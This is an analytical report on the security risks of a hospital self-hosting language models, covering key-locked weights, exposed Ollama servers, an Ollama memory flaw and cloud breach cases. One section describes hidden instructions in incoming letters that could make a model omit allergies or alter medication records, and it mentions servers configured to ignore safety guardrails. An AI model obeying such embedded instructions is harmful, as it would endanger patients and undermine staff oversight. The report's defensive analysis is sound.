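Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of training it to withhold that knowledge. Casper and colleagues argue that filtering data before the main training may be key to safeguards that survive tampering, since fine-tuning cannot simply uncover what the model never learned. But a model that knew little about viruses or poisons would be less useful to a hospital's infectious-disease ward or emergency department.

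In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose releasing one set of weights with two levels of ability. A secret key specifies how to swap the positions of about 5% of the parameters. Without the key, the model works normally but lacks the restricted abilities. A hospital laboratory with a good reason to use those abilities could receive the key and still run the model on its own machines.

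To build such a model, the developer trains both arrangements together from the start, then teaches the restricted material only to the arrangement that needs the key. In one experiment, a model memorised facts about 400 invented people and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. A larger model learned Spanish in the same way. The extra training can be as little as about 5% of the main training. El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock also resists attempts to recover the abilities through fine-tuning.

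They used languages and invented facts as stand-ins because their models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, were too small for tests of dangerous abilities. Beam is more than 700 times the size of the larger one. Developers also cannot add the lock to a model they have already trained, and if the full key leaked, they could not take back the copies people had downloaded.

Neither approach would stop the billing clerk from using the model to fake invoices, because the clerk needs a model that writes convincing letters, and the hospital installed this one to work with letters.

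### The harms that matter inside a hospital

Hidden instructions probably deserve more of the hospital's attention than requests for help with weapons, because letters that could contain them arrive from outside every day. Few staff are likely to want a weapon, and those who do could download the same model at home and use it without the hospital's filters. Weapons-related refusals matter more to the developer, who has to decide whether to release the weights to everyone.

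The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on what the hospital connects to the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If the hospital's model only summarises letters, an instruction hidden in one might make it leave out a drug allergy, which is serious, but a doctor who reads the original letter can catch the omission. If the model can also file documents and change records, the same letter could cause it to alter a patient's medication list without anyone noticing.

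The hospital can limit this damage whichever model it picks by letting the summariser read letters but not change records, and by requiring a person to approve anything the model files. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions, since training alone has not made any model immune.

When it compares models, the hospital should give most weight to hijacking tests and to medical tests like that of Li and colleagues. It should also check how often each model refuses legitimate questions. An emergency doctor who asks about a lethal dose is usually treating a patient, and a refusal could delay care.

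## Internet scans and software flaws on self-hosted model servers

An attacker who can reach the hospital's model server directly doesn't need to hide instructions in a letter. Security researchers regularly search for exposed servers, meaning servers that anyone can reach over the public internet, whether or not they require a login. Their counts range from about a thousand to more than 300,000, mostly because they looked in different places and counted different things.

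### How a scan finds a model server

A program that accepts requests over a network listens on a numbered port. Ollama normally uses port 11434, and vLLM uses port 8000. Anyone who contacts that port gets a reply that often names the software, such as "Ollama is running". Search companies such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys contact addresses across the internet and store the replies. A researcher can then look up the machines that replied like an Ollama server without contacting any of them.

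Researchers have to send a server a request to find out whether it requires a login. In a September 2025 study, Cisco sent Ollama servers a harmless prompt with a known answer. A correct answer meant strangers could use the model, while an "unauthorized" or "forbidden" code meant some access control was in place.

Cisco's results are harder to interpret. The company found 1,139 Ollama servers, of which 214 (18.8%) answered with a live model. The rest had no model ready but still accepted requests from anyone, so a stranger could have loaded a model onto them.

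A server may fail to answer for reasons unrelated to security, such as a slow model. For Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), researchers sent two questions to about 10,600 servers, one about the model's purpose and one about its instructions. Roughly 1,500 servers answered at least one question, but 447 of them answered only one, even though a login would normally have blocked both.

### Why the counts differ

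Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA to search for 15 programs that people use to run or build on AI models. They found 320,102 services in April 2025, about half of them Ollama. Their total includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that may have nothing to do with a language model. It also counts services rather than machines, and 6,206 of the services shared one domain name and two internet addresses.

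Cisco's much smaller count came from a trial of a new search tool that relied on Shodan. The tool found more than 1,000 servers in its first ten minutes. Cisco warns that the tool could find only servers Shodan had indexed and mostly missed those on unusual ports. Censys, which scans every port, found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on ports other than the standard one.

*Silent Brothers*, a study by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, counted 175,108 Ollama hosts that appeared at any point in 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

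The security company Intruder searched for servers by domain name, using public logs that record the names on websites' encryption certificates. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes collecting names that began with "ai" or "llm" or suggested popular AI tools. The search found about a million exposed services, including more than 5,200 Ollama servers. This method misses servers that have no domain name or whose name doesn't suggest AI. More than 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name.

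| Study | Period | Source of addresses | What the researchers counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA | Services running 15 programs | 320,102, including 155,423 for Ollama |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan | Ollama servers open to strangers | 1,139 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Its own scans | Ollama hosts | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
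| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | Censys scans | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Marr (Intruder) | 2026 | Certificate logs | Ollama servers with telling names | Over 5,200 |

Much of the gap between the two Censys figures comes from the different lengths of time they cover. Suppose 20,000 servers are reachable on any given day, and each day 500 of them disappear and 500 new ones take their place. After 293 days, a researcher counting every server seen at least once would reach 20,000 + 292 × 500, or 166,000. Some of the "new" servers may be old ones, because many home internet connections change address from time to time.

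The counts are also inflated by honeypots, fake servers that security researchers set up to watch how attackers behave. Censys found that more than half of the Ollama hosts in its one-day snapshot were in a single Amazon network, and that most of those ran 49 or more services, which is odd for a real server. When Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, the total fell by half. SentinelLABS does not describe a similar step, so its 175,108 hosts may include many honeypots.

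Hou and colleagues found 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025, about 15 times Censys's filtered count from that September. The number of real servers almost certainly didn't fall by 93% in five months. Censys's filtered snapshot is the best guide to how many Ollama servers are reachable at one time, and it suggests around ten thousand. A later scan by the security company Rapid7 supports this. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026.

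Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. But 113,926 of them ran n8n, a tool that connects AI models to other software, so the total isn't a count of self-hosted models.

### Default settings as a cause

Marr's figures cover four products with different default settings, so they can be used for a rough test of whether defaults cause servers to be open. Open WebUI is a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, and Flowise and Langflow are tools for building AI workflows.

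| Product | Default setting | Servers found | Without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | No login, but reachable only from the same machine | 5,200 | 1,652 | 32% |
| Langflow | Signs visitors in automatically | 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | API open without a login | 2,650 | 92 | 3.5% |
| Open WebUI | Requires an account | 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

The totals are minimums, so the true shares are slightly lower. The default for Flowise comes from *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) by LeakIX, a company that scans for exposed systems. Langflow has traditionally signed visitors in as administrators unless the operator turned this off.

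Ollama's share is about 160 times that of Open WebUI, which fits the idea that defaults matter. But if only defaults mattered, Flowise and Langflow should have shares closer to Ollama's. Operators of Flowise and Langflow may be more careful, since these tools often store passwords for other systems. Marr also used different tests, sending a greeting to the Ollama servers but counting Flowise servers that showed their workflows and settings to visitors.

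In Hou and colleagues' samples, 80% of Ollama services responded to requests without a login, compared with 0.5% of Open WebUI services. But only 3% of vLLM services did, even though vLLM doesn't require an API key. Some of the services counted as vLLM may not have been working vLLM servers, since vLLM was among the programs that appeared thousands of times under a few shared domain names.

Marr also treats the 31% of Ollama servers that answered as an increase from the 18% in Cisco's study. The comparison isn't valid, because the other servers in Cisco's study were open too but had no model ready to answer. Neither figure is the share of all Ollama servers that lack a login.

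Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Only 2% had an "HTTP authentication gate", a login that the web server itself requires. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because programs such as Open WebUI show their own sign-in page instead.

### Two defaults in Ollama

SentinelLABS and Cornelißen confirm that other machines can't reach a normal Ollama installation until someone changes a setting, although Hou and colleagues write that Ollama is open to the internet by default.

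The confusion may come partly from Docker, a program that runs software in containers. The example command in Ollama's Docker instructions opens the port to other machines. Cornelißen adds that Docker makes this traffic bypass ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. An administrator could block the port in ufw, see the rule in place and still have a server that strangers can use.

So for an ordinary installation, the person who opened the server to the network shares the blame. But Ollama doesn't require a login once the server is exposed. If the integrator in the weekend test had exposed only Open WebUI by mistake, a stranger would have reached a sign-in page, while exposing Ollama would have let the stranger use the model immediately.

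LeakIX argues that users are not always at fault when software starts without a login, because the maintainer chose that design. This argument fits Flowise better than Ollama, whose maintainer chose a safe network setting. Hou and colleagues want software to accept only local connections by default and to require a login for sensitive functions even on a local machine. That login would be a nuisance for someone trying out a model on a laptop, but a maintainer could avoid most of the annoyance by requiring it only when the operator opens the server to other machines.

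### Why the scans give no rate for firms

The share of firms' model servers left open is the number of open servers that firms own divided by the total number of model servers they run. Internet scans provide neither number. If firms owned 2,000 open servers, the share would be 10% with a total of 20,000 servers and 0.2% with a total of a million.

Many exposed servers probably belong to hobbyists. SentinelLABS placed 32% of hosts with the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom and residential networks. When it sorted them by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Between 16% and 19% fit no category, depending on the method. A cloud address doesn't identify the owner, since a hospital and a student can rent the same kind of machine.

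Occasionally, details on a server reveal its owner or purpose. Cisco could identify some owners from the names of their customised models. Marr writes that some servers were clearly meant to process sensitive medical data, but Marr's example reads more like a wellness chatbot offering help with anxiety and sleep.

Internet scans miss well-hidden servers, such as University Hospital Bonn's, and servers that are open only to people inside an organisation. If the hospital group's 2,000 staff could all reach Ollama directly over the internal network, the billing clerk could bypass the web page and any filter installed there.

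The scans show that open model servers are common enough for anyone to find one within minutes, but not that self-hosting firms are usually careless or that a particular firm would have been safer with a hosted service.

### What strangers could reach through an open server

SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised tool use, meaning they had a model that could call other software. It interprets this as a sign that the systems were set up to work with outside software. This reading may overstate the danger, because Ollama reports tool use as a feature of the model, whether or not anyone has connected a tool.

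Document stores may be a bigger concern for a hospital. Rapid7 found embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, on 28% of open Ollama servers. It suspects that many were connected to internal documents. LeakIX found such a document store open to anyone, with more than a hundred pages about uranium mining. The hospital's letters could leak the same way if its document store didn't require a login, even if its model server required one.

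SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety guardrails. A stranger who reached one of these hosts would face neither a provider's monitoring nor the model's usual refusals.

### SentinelLABS's "governance inversion"

SentinelLABS writes that responsibility for running open-weight models is spread across thousands of homes and server rooms, while nearly everyone depends on models from a few developers. It calls this a "governance inversion" because governance frameworks traditionally assume the opposite. The three most common model families in its data were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. One compressed file format appeared on 48% of hosts, so a flaw in how software handles that format could affect a large share of them at once.

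SentinelLABS concludes that developers and others need ways to monitor models after release, report flaws and coordinate responses to misuse. This is reasonable for problems in the models themselves, but Meta can't add a login to a user's Ollama server, and a hospital that switched from Llama to Gemma would still have the same open port.

The maintainer of the serving software has more influence over these risks. SentinelLABS searched only for Ollama, so every host in its data ran that program. Ollama's maintainer could change the default for all new installations and publish a fix, but could not make operators install it.

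### The Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482

On 2 February 2026, the data-security company Cyera reported a serious flaw to Ollama's maintainer. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that Ollama did not check a model file's stated size against its actual size. If the stated size was too large, Ollama could read past the end of the file's data into other parts of its own memory, and an attacker could then retrieve what it had read.

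That memory could hold users' prompts, the instructions given to models, and settings such as passwords and keys for other services. On the hospital's server, it might have contained parts of letters that the model was summarizing. The attacker needed no login and no help from a user. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists the severity as 9.1 out of 10 on one scale and 8.8 on a newer one.

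Ollama's maintainer acknowledged the report on 25 February, after a reminder, and shared a fix. The fix became public the same day and was included in version 0.17.1. The release notes for that version, as reproduced on GitHub (2026), list six changes, including lower memory use and support for another kind of model, but none mentions security. Cyera says it warned the maintainer on 26 February that users would not know the update was urgent unless the maintainer flagged it as a security fix.

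The flaw also needed a catalogue number, which many security tools use to recognise vulnerable software. Ollama's maintainer asked Cyera to apply for one. Cyera applied to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, on 2 March and asked again on 26 March, but did not get a number. It then applied to Echo, another organisation that can assign these numbers, on 26 April and received one two days later.

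| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a diligent deployer could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reported the flaw privately | Nothing about the flaw, but Ollama documented that its API had no login |
| 25 February | The fix became public | A new version was available, with no security warning in its notes |
| 28 April | Echo assigned a number | Nothing new |
| 4 May | The catalogue entry became public | The flaw, the affected versions, the fix and temporary protections |
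| 5 May | Cyera issued an advisory | What might have leaked and which passwords and keys to replace |

Cyera's timeline puts the catalogue entry on 1 May and its technical report on 2 May. It also lists an event on 29 February, which didn't exist in 2026, so the official record is safer to rely on. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also gives 4 May.

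During the 68 days between the fix and the catalogue entry, deployers who installed every update promptly were protected, but those who prioritized only security updates had no reason to hurry with this one. A programmer following Ollama's code could have seen a change titled "ensure tensor size is valid" and guessed its purpose. A hospital can't reasonably be expected to do that, though an attacker looking for unannounced fixes might well do it.

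Hospitals also have good reason not to install every new version immediately, because an update can break a system that doctors rely on. But Ollama releases new versions so quickly that a hospital testing each one for two weeks would never have caught up. According to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), the software had reached version 0.40.17 by 10 November.

Even after the flaw was public, news of it reached deployers unevenly. On 8 May, an automatic tool proposed the update to a GitHub project that was still using version 0.3.6. On 12 May, Keshri (2026) opened an entry about the flaw in Red Hat's tracking system for Fedora, a version of Linux. Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0* records a proposal to replace a version that predates the fix in a US defence software repository. Version 0.24.0 came out after the disclosure, so the repository still had the old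 version at that point, although outsiders cannot tell whether anyone was using it.

A deployer could have avoided most of the danger without knowing about the flaw. MITRE's record includes recommendations to allow connections only from trusted networks, require a login through a separate gateway and limit the server's outgoing connections. These precautions were already sensible before February because Ollama had no login of its own. A hospital that put the server on the open internet without them would bear much of the blame for a leak. It would bear much less if only staff could reach the server and one of them had used the flaw in March.

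The maintainer deserves blame for the missing warning. Adding a line to the release notes would have taken almost no effort, and Cyera had explained why it mattered. Cyera could also have warned the public in March instead of waiting for a number from MITRE, though that would have alerted attackers too. Neither Cyera nor the maintainer could control how long MITRE took.

Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, but it didn't explain its method or report how many ran a vulnerable version. The figure is about 28 times the count in Censys's filtered snapshot from September 2025, so it probably overstates how many real servers were reachable at one time. Cyera also says Ollama accepts connections from all networks by default, which MITRE's record contradicts.

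*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that no one had confirmed an attack using the flaw by 10 May. But an attack would have left no errors in Ollama's logs. A hospital whose vulnerable server had been open to the internet would have had to replace its keys and work out whether it had a data breach to report, possibly without ever learning whether anyone had taken anything.

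NewMaxx also describes two flaws in the program that updates Ollama on Windows. The updater didn't check whether an update was genuine, so someone who could interfere with the download might install malicious software. The security company Striga reported the problem in January, but the maintainer acknowledged the report and then stopped responding. No fix was available on 10 May, and users were advised to turn off automatic updates. Windows users who did so had to install the February fix by hand.

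### Criminal use of open servers

Criminals can use an open server without exploiting a software flaw. Sysdig, a cloud security company, documents an attacker who found an Ollama server that required no login, checked that it would answer and connected a hacking tool to its model. Sysdig compares this with "LLMjacking", the theft of access to other people's AI accounts. An open server lacks the usage limits and bills that usually come with a hosted service and may alert the owner of a stolen key, and no provider monitors its requests.

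Rapid7's November scan suggests that many strangers have at least tried out such servers. Cornelißen reports signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers, or 54.8%. Rapid7 looked only at the list of models on each server, where a model that a stranger has added will appear:

- On 3,091 servers, the list contained names that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own address.
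- On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare numeric address. When a server does this, whoever runs that address learns that it obeys commands and can connect to the outside.
- On 55, names contained paths to files, including files that store passwords. This shows what the visitors wanted, but not that they got it.

Some servers had more than one of these signs. The people who left them were not necessarily all criminals, since a security researcher testing access could leave a similar marker. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently gone five months without noticing or removing them.

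Owners may also pay for other people's use. Of the open servers, 79% listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in to an Ollama account, strangers could have used these models through that account. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many owners had signed in. On exposed servers, Marr found 518 models that passed requests on to well-known commercial models.

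This should also concern a hospital whose server is well protected. If a staff member picks one of the cloud models from the list, the letter leaves the hospital, which chose Ollama to prevent that. The administrator can turn off Ollama's cloud features with a single setting.

SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use open servers to produce spam, phishing messages and disinformation at the owner's expense. They might also route traffic through a server to make it appear to come from the owner's address. If this happened to the hospital, investigators might contact it first, and without its own logs the hospital would struggle to show that an outsider was responsible.

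Rapid7 advises owners to treat the whole server as compromised if they find a model they can't explain. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the server, saving the logs and the list of models, replacing every password and key it could reach, and then rebuilding it from scratch. Deleting the unfamiliar model would remove some evidence and leave any other changes the intruder had made in place.

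## Cloud breaches and how blame was divided between provider and customer

A hospital that buys a hosted service avoids most of the open ports and missed updates that researchers find on self-hosted servers. But hosted services also leak data, sometimes exposing about a hundred million people at once. Cloud companies and their customers have argued for more than a decade over who is to blame, and regulators and courts have decided some of these disputes. Their decisions give a hospital some idea of who might be blamed if an AI system leaked the hospital's letters.

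### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide security tasks with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. Amazon says that AWS handles "security of the cloud" and the customer handles "security in the cloud". AWS guards the buildings, maintains the machines and patches the software underneath its services. The customer secures whatever it puts there and configures the controls that AWS provides. The customer does more of the work when the service is more basic.

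Suppose the hospital group buys three cloud products. Its appointment system is finished software that staff open in a browser, so the provider patches and runs nearly all of it. The group uses a managed platform to run a statistics program that its own analysts wrote. The provider maintains the operating system, but the group has to fix faults in the program. The group rents a bare server with suitable processors for its language model, and must install and patch everything on it, including the serving software.

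| Task | Finished software | Managed platform | Rented server | Own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding and repairing the machines | Provider | Provider | Provider | Hospital |
| Patching the operating system | Provider | Provider | Hospital | Hospital |
| Patching the application | Provider | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Managing staff accounts and access | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
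| Deciding what data to store | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

The hospital manages its staff accounts in every case, but with finished software it can only choose among the login options the provider offers, and the provider decides which are on by default. The model doesn't settle who is at fault when a customer leaves a weak default in place, or who compensates the patients after a breach.

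### Capital One's firewall

In 2019 an intruder copied customer data from Capital One, a US bank that had moved much of its computing to AWS. The data covered about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to ORX News. The bank blamed a "specific configuration vulnerability", according to *Capital One fined $80M by regulators over 2019 data breach*. The intruder, a former Amazon engineer, sent requests through a misconfigured firewall to obtain temporary AWS credentials, which gave access to far more storage than the firewall needed.

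Under the shared responsibility model, Capital One had to configure the firewall and limit what its credentials could open, so the bank could have prevented the theft. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $80 million for failures that began before the theft. The bank had moved important systems to the cloud without effective risk assessments, and then took too long to correct the deficiencies (OCC, 2020). The OCC gave it some credit for how it notified customers and repaired the damage. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. CIO Dive reported that the Federal Reserve also gave the bank's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management.

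The fine was a small part of what the breach cost Capital One. The bank reportedly spent more than $100 million on its response, and it later settled a customer class action for $190 million. The customers had also sued Amazon. The OCC supervises banks, so its fine on Capital One doesn't show whether Amazon was also at fault.

In November 2019, AWS introduced a version of its credential service that is much harder to exploit in this way. The older version stayed available, and customers had to switch themselves. AWS could evidently make its customers' mistakes less dangerous, even though customers were responsible for preventing them.

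### Stolen passwords at Snowflake's customers

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In the spring of 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen usernames and passwords. They copied data from at least 165 organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). The stolen data included AT&T's call and text records for roughly 110 million people. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that AT&T acknowledged protecting the database with only a username and password.

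Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, investigated the thefts and traced the passwords mostly to malware on computers that did not belong to Snowflake. At least 79.7% of the accounts the criminals used had credentials that had leaked before, according to a Mandiant analysis quoted by TechTarget. The affected accounts did not require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* adds that some customers had not changed the credentials for as long as four years and had not limited logins to trusted locations. Snowflake and the firms it hired to investigate maintained that nobody had breached Snowflake's own systems, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

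Any of these customers could probably have kept the criminals out by requiring a second login factor, but their failure to change a poor default setting does not excuse Snowflake for choosing it. Snowflake could have protected all of them by requiring a second factor for everyone. BTW Media's *Snowflake's credential theft campaign and the limits of shared responsibility* points out that Snowflake ran the login system that accepted the stolen passwords and could see activity across all its customers. Similar strange logins in dozens of accounts are strong evidence of a campaign, which a customer who notices one strange login in its own account does not have.

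So far, the known payments have come from Snowflake's customers. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). AT&T agreed to pay $177 million, but only $28 million of that is for this breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Agrees to Pay $177 Million to Settle 2024 Data Breach Suits* (2025). That is about 25 cents for each of the 110 million people. Most of them will not have filed a claim, so those who did get more. A judge approved the settlement on 2 October 2026, and AARP's *AT&T Customers Could Get $5K in $177M Settlement* puts some payments for the 2024 breach at $6.50 to $8.10.

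Snowflake itself still faces lawsuits, which a federal court in Montana is handling together. According to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, they all allege that Snowflake is jointly responsible for protecting the data because it operates under a "shared responsibility" model. Cloud companies use that phrase to limit their duties, but the plaintiffs cite it as a reason to hold Snowflake liable. In October 2025 the judge let the consumers' case go ahead. Negligence claims by parents and students in Los Angeles also survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). Neither ruling establishes that Snowflake was at fault. The US Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) shows that the Montana court was still receiving new cases in August 2026.

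From October 2024, Snowflake required a second factor by default for password logins in new accounts. It also promised to block every password-only login by November 2025. It later moved that deadline to August 2026, and then to October 2026, according to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*. Customers had complained that the earlier schedule was too complex, and many had programs that logged in automatically with a password. The maintainer of a tool such as Ollama would probably meet similar resistance if it began requiring logins, and the resistance will grow as more systems rely on the current default.

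### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft links to China began reading email that Microsoft hosts for governments and companies. They reached 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents, gives these figures in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

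The hackers had a signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to certify that somebody has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Its staff used to replace such keys by hand, but they stopped in 2021 after the process was linked to a major outage, and nothing alerted them to the age of the keys still in use. A separate flaw let the consumer key open business accounts too, so the hackers could enter essentially any mailbox on the service. Strong passwords and a second login factor would not have protected a customer, because the hackers never had to log in.

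Only Microsoft could have prevented the attack. The board found that other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected it, and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key but did not find the answer. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024.

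Microsoft did not notice the intrusion either. The State Department detected it because it paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of mailbox access. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated this alarm and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

Few, if any, of the other victims had bought this log. Microsoft turned it on for them after the discovery, but it recorded only what happened from then on, so the Commerce Department could not fully assess what the hackers had done in its accounts. Buying the log would not have been enough. According to the board, few organisations analysed it in detail, and smaller ones would find that difficult. State's team had three years' experience of investigating odd mailbox access, which a clinic with one IT technician does not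 have.

Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent. About a month later, the FBI told him that someone had broken into his account.

The board could make recommendations but not fine anyone. The victims had to investigate their own losses, and compensation could not restore the secrecy of the stolen diplomatic emails.

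Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, eight days after State's report, and by 3 July it had fixed the flaw for every customer. That month it also announced that customers with standard licences would get more of its security logs, including the mailbox log, at no extra cost. The board wanted all cloud companies to provide basic audit logs free. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, an account of the review, former member Joyce (2024) credits Microsoft with significant work since then to improve its foundations.

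The board also notes that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws in their own systems when customers have nothing to install. Deployers learned of the Ollama flaw late, but they eventually got a public record listing the affected versions. Customers of a hosted service may never learn of a flaw that the provider quietly fixed.

### The fine on Advanced

Advanced Computer Software Group provides software and IT services to Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and other healthcare organisations. In August 2022 hackers got into systems of its health and care subsidiary through a customer account that had no second login factor. Their ransomware attack disrupted NHS 111, the phone line for urgent medical advice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, found that Advanced's security failings had put the data of 79,404 people at risk and fined the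 company £3.07 million in March 2025, according to the ICO's *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025).

The law firm Michalsons reports that the ICO first proposed a fine of £6.09 million and lowered it after hearing from Advanced. Advanced accepted the findings and agreed to pay the fine, none of which went to the patients.

Advanced, which handled data on behalf of healthcare organisations, was the first data processor the ICO had fined, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider*. UK law, like the GDPR, gives processors their own duty to keep data secure. The main change was a legal precedent, from which other processors now know that the regulator will enforce that duty.

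The attackers got into Advanced's systems in much the same way as in the Snowflake thefts, but this time the provider paid. One reason is that American consumers sued the companies they had dealt with, which then settled, while the ICO could apply a security duty directly to the supplier. The ICO also held Advanced responsible for an intrusion through a customer's account. An integrator that keeps remote access to a hospital's letters would be in a similar position, and could not safely assume that missing login checks were only the hospital's responsibility.

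### A forecast that became a statistic

Security companies often repeat that 95% or 99% of cloud security failures are the customer's fault. Both numbers are forecasts by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, not counts of past breaches. In 2015 Gartner predicted that customers would be at fault for 95% of such failures through 2020, and in 2019 it predicted 99% through 2025. People have quoted these forecasts so often that they now treat them as measurements.

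Testing the forecast would require collecting a representative sample of cloud failures and judging who was at fault in each. The Capital One breach fits the forecast, while the Microsoft breach contradicts it. The Snowflake thefts could be evidence for or against it, depending on how much one blames the default setting.

Even if customers do cause 99% of cloud security failures, that figure could mislead, because it counts failures and not the firms they affect. Suppose 99 firms each leave a database open, and one provider loses a key that exposes 100 other firms that use its service. Customers caused 99% of those failures, but 100 of the 199 affected firms had done nothing wrong.

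### Breach statistics from Verizon and IBM

The largest recent set of measured data is Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that Verizon analysed about 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, nearly twice as many as the year before.

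According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches. Flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% from the previous year.

These two results have opposing implications for a hospital. The first weighs against self-hosting, because the hospital would have to install the patches itself, and most organisations are slow to do so. Hive Security's *Verizon DBIR 2026 remediation paradox* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were already known to exploit, up from 32 days a year earlier, and fully fixed only 26% of them.

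Verizon defines third parties broadly, so the second result is not necessarily a reason to avoid outside providers. In the 2024 edition of its report, the category included breaches through flaws in another company's software. If the 2026 figure still includes those, a hospital that lost letters through the Ollama flaw would be part of the 48%, even though no provider ever held its data.

Verizon gets its cases from many contributors, including security companies and public agencies, so its sample depends on who contributes and which breaches they see. The jump in confirmed breaches may be partly due to more contributions. The figures also cover how attackers got in rather than who was at fault, so they can't be used to confirm or refute Gartner's forecast.

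IBM asks a different question, about what breaches cost. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran the 2026 study for IBM with 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*. IBM compared the breaches by where the organisations kept the data. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* gives these results:

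| Where the data was | Average cost of a breach |
|---|---|
| On the organisation's own premises | $4.56 million |
| Public cloud | $5.38 million |
| Several kinds of location | $5.39 million |

*The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) reports an overall average of $4.99 million, which fits these figures better than the ASIS headline does.

Thirty percent of the breaches involved data kept on the organisation's own premises, more than for any other location. IBM says this is because local storage "places the sole responsibility for patching, physical security, and access management" on internal staff. That may be true, but the 30% does not show it without knowing how much of their data organisations kept on their premises. If they kept half of it there, for example, local data would have had fewer breaches than its share. IBM also studied only organisations that had already had a breach,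 so its data cannot show how likely a breach is on an organisation's premises or in the cloud.

The lower breach costs do not show that local hosting is safer, because firms with local systems may be smaller or store fewer records, and IBM's averages do not separate those effects from the effect of location. IBM also sells cloud, AI and security products.

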